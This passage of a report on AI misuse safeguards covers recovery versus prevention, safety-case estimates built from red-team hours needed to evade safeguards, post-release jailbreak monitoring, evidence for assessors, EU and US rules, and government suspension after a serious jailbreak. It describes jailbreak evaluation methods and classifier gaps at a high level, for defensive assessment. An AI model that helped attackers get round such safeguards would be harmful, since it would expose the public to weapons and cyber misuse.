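| A working attack on software | Patch the flaw | Help those attacked before the patch |
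| Instructions for a weapon | Help police find the user | Remove the knowledge |
| Injury or death | Compensate victims or their families | Reverse it |

How much an organisation should rely on recovery depends on whether harm accumulates gradually and whether anyone can reverse it. Without a cap, the refund theft grows every hour, so halving the time to detect and contain a jailbreak would halve the retailer's expected loss, as would halving the chance of one. When a medical record leaks, most of the harm is done as soon as an outsider reads it. Responding in one hour instead of two may protect other patients, but it doesn't help the patient whose record was read.

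Who suffers the harm also matters. The retailer can accept a maximum loss of $12,000 because it would be losing its own money. An AI developer has no right to accept a small risk of a chemical attack on behalf of the people who might die in it, and no fund could properly compensate them. Recovery is therefore a poor substitute for prevention when a single successful jailbreak could cause deaths, expose permanent secrets or spread a dangerous ability beyond anyone's control. For these harms, stricter safeguards are justified even if they cause more over-refusals, and developers have good reason to limit access to vetted users or withhold the ability altogether.

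Companies that deploy language models have a similar choice. The NCSC post advises that a language model may not suit a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. For example, a hospital might want an assistant that can change patients' drug doses. The hospital could correct a wrong dose in its records within seconds of finding it, but that would not help a patient who had already received it. The hospital could instead let the assistant suggest a dose and require a pharmacist to check and enter it.

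## How to judge whether the whole process is adequate

The hospital's board has to decide whether an assistant is safe enough for one purpose, and a regulator may have to decide the same about a model that millions of people use. Both need to judge the developer's testing, updating and recovery together. There is no agreed way to tell whether safeguards against biological misuse are effective or how they compare across models, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI.

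A safety case can organise the evidence into a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low in a stated use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of a safety case from a British defence standard and describes two versions for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model is too weak to help with the harm. The second version is for a model that has dangerous abilities, where the developer has to argue that safeguards keep people from using those abilities.

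### From red-team hours to an estimate of risk

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, some of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, work through an argument of the latter kind for a hypothetical developer. The developer claims that its assistant will add no more than a set amount of expected harm a year, measured in deaths or money.

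1. **Write the requests.** Experts work out how a novice would go about causing the harm and write requests for the help that person would need. A novice here has little relevant experience and less than $30,000.
2. **Measure the effort.** Red-teamers try to get the requests answered. The developer plots the hours each tester spends against the number of requests fulfilled, then extends the curves beyond the end of the test.
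3. **Add the effect of account bans.** Constant bans would leave testers little time to look for jailbreaks, so nobody loses an account in the main test. The developer tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account. If that takes eight hours and a tester would have lost three accounts, the developer adds 24 hours.
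4. **Estimate the attackers.** Experts estimate how many people will try each year, how long each will persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success would do.
5. **Calculate the added risk.** The developer compares the expected harm with the safeguarded model available and the expected harm without any model.
6. **Check the response time.** The developer simulates a sudden collapse of its safeguards and checks that it could act before the risk passed the limit.

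The calculation in step 5 treats safeguards purely as a delay. If attackers would make Q requests a day to an unprotected model, r requests take them r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r) days of evasion, so

chance of success after r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance after r/Q days without them.

The added risk is then a × D × (P₁ − P₀), where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a success. P₁ and P₀ are the average chances of success with the safeguarded model and with no model. (The paper's formula for the case with no model contains the success curve for the unprotected model, apparently a misprint.)

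In a hypothetical example, an attacker could make two requests a day to an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards adds a day to each request. Each request then takes a day and a half instead of half a day, which is three times as long. In three months, the attacker gets only as far as they would have in one month with an unprotected model.

| Time the attacker will spend | Attempts a year | Chance of success with no model | With an unprotected model | With safeguards |
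|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12 | 0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 3 months | 6 | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 12 months | 2 | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.026 | 0.38 | 0.102 |

The safeguarded model adds 0.076 expected successes a year. If each success did $1 billion of damage, the added risk would be $76 million a year, compared with $354 million for an unprotected model. A developer that limits added risk to $100 million a year could release the safeguarded model.

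### How monitoring can overturn the conclusion

The estimate holds only while the safeguards remain as hard to evade as they were in the test. Clymer and colleagues therefore keep the red team working after release and let it search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this as a continuous signal of risk, which a bounty programme could also provide.

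Suppose a bounty participant finds a method that cuts the extra time per request from a day to six hours. Each request now takes 18 hours instead of 36, so attackers can complete twice as many in the same time. If their chances of success rose to 0.3%, 1.2% and 7%, the added risk would rise to about $222 million, more than twice the limit. The developer would have to repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the model.

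The risk would take time to reach the limit because attackers need weeks or months to use the model's help. In one simulation by Clymer and colleagues, the risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a developer that always responds within one month would have acted in time. But both figures come from example settings, and the researchers call the one-month allowance arbitrary. They also say that a one-month response would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

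### The weakest inputs

The number of attempts is probably the weakest input, since few people who plan such attacks disclose it. If the example assumed 30 attempts a year instead of 20, the added risk would be $114 million and the model would fail. The result also depends heavily on a guess about the most patient attackers, because over half of the added risk comes from the two people who would persist for a year.

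The expected damage and the chances of success also come largely from expert judgement, although tests of the model's abilities inform the chances. Red-team hours are the best-measured input, but even they need extrapolation. If nobody obtains more than five answers during the test, evaluators have to guess how long it would take to obtain 50.

Several simplifications could make the estimate too low:

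- The case covers novices who follow one route to harm. Experts must separately justify the claim that the model adds no serious risk in other ways, for instance by helping a well-funded group.
- The model treats attempts as independent, but a jailbreak posted online helps every attacker at once.
- The example assumes that attackers gain nothing from more than three answers a day. The developer can then update its safeguards after every third success in the test, and real attackers supposedly face the same obstacle. An attacker who can use 30 answers in an afternoon would not.

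Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but think developers can choose cautious versions of them. They call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and warn that too much caution would amount to "crying wolf". An assessor should therefore ask the developer to vary each input and show which changes would reverse the decision. If doubling the number of attackers would reverse it, the developer needs stronger safeguards or a much better reason for its estimate.

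Anthropic made its own case in May 2025 without such a calculation, because it thought nobody could estimate the risk of weapons misuse from solid statistics. Instead, it undertook to identify the most likely routes to harm and put "significant obstacles" in the way. This avoids false precision, but outsiders may disagree about what counts as significant. Anthropic's prediction that effective public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in five to ten was easier to check. Its policy at the time also required it to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk was acceptable. An assessor should ask for this whether or not the developer calculates a risk, since a developer that sets the standard after seeing the results can choose one it already meets.

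### The British principles and FAR.AI's minimum

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* provides a procedure that works with either approach. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent, which attackers it considers and what it assumes. It then describes the safeguards, including the maintenance that keeps them effective, and collects evidence that they work. Third parties should gather some of this evidence or review it. The developer then plans regular reassessments and explains why the evidence and the plan together are sufficient. The institute would like developers to show this explanation to outside reviewers and publish a version without sensitive details.

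These principles let each developer decide how strong its safeguards must be. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards 1.0 (Timm and colleagues, July 2026), published with its leaderboard, requires at a minimum that no known or easily found combination of common jailbreak techniques reliably produce usable help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

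A model that fails this standard has a serious problem, because developers can meet the standard with publicly described defences that several companies already use. Passing is much weaker evidence of adequacy, because version 1.0 excludes adaptive attacks and the tests covered chat, not agents that use tools. A jailbreak that worked on 50 of the 72 requests in a domain would not have counted as universal, and the automated graders missed many real successes. Timm and colleagues think these grading errors do not affect the comparison between models, but the errors could turn a narrow failure into a pass.

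The standard also does not cover how quickly a developer fixes jailbreaks or recovers from them. An assessor can use it to reject a model early, but needs other evidence to approve one.

### Evidence to request

| Evidence | What to ask for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team results | Dates, hours, queries and the exact version tested | Users may have a newer or weaker version |
| Time from report to fix | Every report, including open ones, and when the fix reached all users | An average of closed reports omits the hardest cases |
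| Recurrence of old failures | Regression results for each release, with fresh variations | The safeguards may have learned the stored tests |
| Over-refusal | Rates by subject and type of user, at the settings used in the jailbreak tests | A low average can hide a high rate among biologists |
| Recovery exercises | Times to detect, contain and restore, and what went wrong | Staff may have known the date and the scenario |
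| Coverage | Logs showing that each safeguard ran in every product | Good results in one product do not show that the safeguard is on in another |

An assessor should check test dates first because they are easy to compare with release dates. For example, much of Anthropic's red-teaming evidence for its May 2025 release came from tests of earlier classifiers. The assessor should expect at least automated tests of the version users will get. If the developer has changed the model or a classifier since the last test, it should repeat the test or explain why the change does not matter.

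A block rate means little without a description of the test set. Before that release, Anthropic's classifiers blocked 64.6% of one public set of questions about weapons-related knowledge, 72.3% of a public virology test and 100% of the requests from an internal trial on planning an attack. The public sets leave out the most dangerous questions, and Anthropic did not intend to block everything in them, so the lower figures are less alarming than they look. The 100% could overstate the classifiers' protection if the trial used only plainly worded requests.

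Timm and colleagues cite 2026 research which found that the loss of answer quality caused by jailbreaks disappears as models become more capable. Developers who are reassured by poor answers from an older jailbroken model therefore have little reason to expect them from a new one.

Developers can easily present repair times favourably. A developer might receive 20 serious reports, fix 15 of them in a median of three days and leave five open for three months. It could truthfully advertise a three-day median for completed fixes, although a quarter of the weaknesses remain. Repair time should be measured from when the report arrives, not when the developer confirms it, and a fix that has reached only 1% of users should not count as complete.

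Finding no recurrence of old failures is reassuring only if someone looked properly. To check, an assessor can watch the developer rerun 20 closed reports, each with new variations. The assessor, not the developer, should choose the reports at random. If one fix in ten no longer works, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one failed fix.

Recovery exercises often begin with someone announcing that an attack has happened. This can show that staff know how to switch off a tool, but it leaves out detection, which may take the longest. A better exercise starts with simulated misuse that only a few people know about, at an inconvenient time such as a Saturday night. A board should worry if every exercise succeeds, because the exercises may be too easy.

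Coverage may be the easiest item to check. The assessor lists every product and internal platform that uses the model, then sends each one a harmless prompt that the classifier is designed to block. This check would probably have revealed within a day that the classifiers were off on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

### What the law requires and what companies promise

The European Union's AI Act is binding. According to Georgetown University's CSET, Article 55(1) requires companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate those models, assess and reduce systemic risks (broadly, large-scale harms), track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. According to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026 by requesting information, obtaining access to models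 or recalling them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. A company can sign it to help show that it complies with the AI Act, or use another method. The European Commission offers signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. Signatories recognise the importance of continuously assessing whether their safeguards work, but this is less definite than a timetable for tests. According to the law firm BCLP, they must also give the Commission's AI Office a safety report before they put a model on the market.

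The code is more specific about incidents. According to Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories submit a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. BCLP gives the first deadline as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. But another law firm, Latham & Watkins, points out that the code leaves open the criteria for reporting a serious incident. A developer might therefore conclude that it need not report a universal jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm.

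An assessor should check three US state laws: California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027; and Illinois's SB 315, which provides for audits from 2028. A developer that complies with one may not comply with the others, so the assessor should read each statute to see which developers it covers, what counts as an incident and when the time limit for reporting starts. A developer that says it already follows a provision that is not yet in effect is making a voluntary promise.

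METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish policies for severe risks. Four more joined later, and METR counted twelve companies with published policies. Anthropic's commitment to reassess its safeguards at least once a year comes from one such policy. A company can usually rewrite its own policy, so an assessor should keep a dated copy and ask about any commitment that has disappeared.

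### Who should decide after a serious jailbreak

According to the think tank CNAS, the export controls that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 were the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. Two weeks later, on 26 June 2026, CNAS proposed a standing process for the US government. Two federal agencies would rate jailbreaks and meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders currently had the advantage.

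The government's response would then depend on the jailbreak's severity. It could range from having the jailbreak fixed, to requiring wider changes to the safeguards or limiting access to verified users, to suspending public access. The government could also protect likely targets, for example by helping to secure computer systems that a jailbroken model could attack. CNAS does not define how severe a jailbreak must be for each response, so its proposal would better inform a decision to suspend access but would not settle when suspension is justified.

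There is a good case for letting a government order a developer to withdraw its model. Even an honest developer may act too slowly, because it loses revenue by withdrawing the model and other people bear much of the harm from leaving it available. Officials may also have secret information about who is using a jailbreak. Finally, a developer that knows the government can intervene has more reason to prepare narrower measures.

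The main argument against letting officials suspend any model with a jailbreak is that almost every model has one, so they could suspend nearly any model and use that power to punish a company they disliked. Developers and researchers might also stop reporting weaknesses if a report could lead to a product being shut down. After a suspension, attackers could move to another model, but hospitals and small businesses might not be able to switch as quickly.

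If officials see a 1% chance that a jailbreak will lead to $10 billion of damage in the ten days before a fix is ready, the expected damage is $100 million. A suspension that costs users $5 million a day, or $50 million in total, is then worthwhile. But if four out of five likely attackers could do the same damage with another model, the suspension prevents only $20 million of expected damage, which is less than it costs. Officials therefore need to compare the jailbreak with other available tools before they act, or within days of acting if the danger is too urgent to wait.

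An emergency power seems justified for irreversible harms if the law limits it. Officials should have to put their evidence in writing, show it to the developer and explain why restricting a feature or a group of users would not be enough. The order should expire after a few days unless an independent body renews it. The government's letter about Fable 5, which gave no specifics, would not have met these conditions.

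### The cost to small deployers

A small company that builds a product on someone else's model has little influence over any of this. It loses money if the developer fixes a jailbreak slowly, if an update blocks its customers' legitimate requests, or if a government suspends the model. It may also be unable to negotiate its contract with the developer. If the contract limits the developer's liability to one month's fees of $2,000, and a jailbreak costs the company $40,000, the company bears $38,000 of the loss even if the developer ignored earlier warnings.

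Good updates also cost the company money. If the developer changes a safeguard twice a month and each change takes $300 of staff time to check, the company spends $7,200 a year. A much larger company might spend about the same and hardly notice. If 10,000 small companies each did this work separately, they would spend $72 million a year in total, much of it on identical tests.

The developer could do the shared part once and, with each update, publish which kinds of request it now blocks more often, by how much, and how users can report a mistake. It could also announce routine changes in advance and let customers try them first, though urgent fixes cannot wait for this.

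The code of practice helps a little because, according to the Future of Life Institute, it requires signatories to give downstream developers, users and others clear channels for reporting incidents. But a small company also needs to know when it will get an answer. Regulators could require model developers to acknowledge these reports within a fixed time and to publish how long they take to fix the serious problems.

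It would be fair to divide the cost according to what each side can control. Only the developer can retrain the model and its classifiers, so it should pay when it leaves a known, serious weakness open without good reason. The deploying company chooses the assistant's tools and spending limits, so it should bear losses that a sensible limit would have prevented. If an assistant can approve unlimited refunds because the deploying company never set a cap, the developer should not cover the whole loss.
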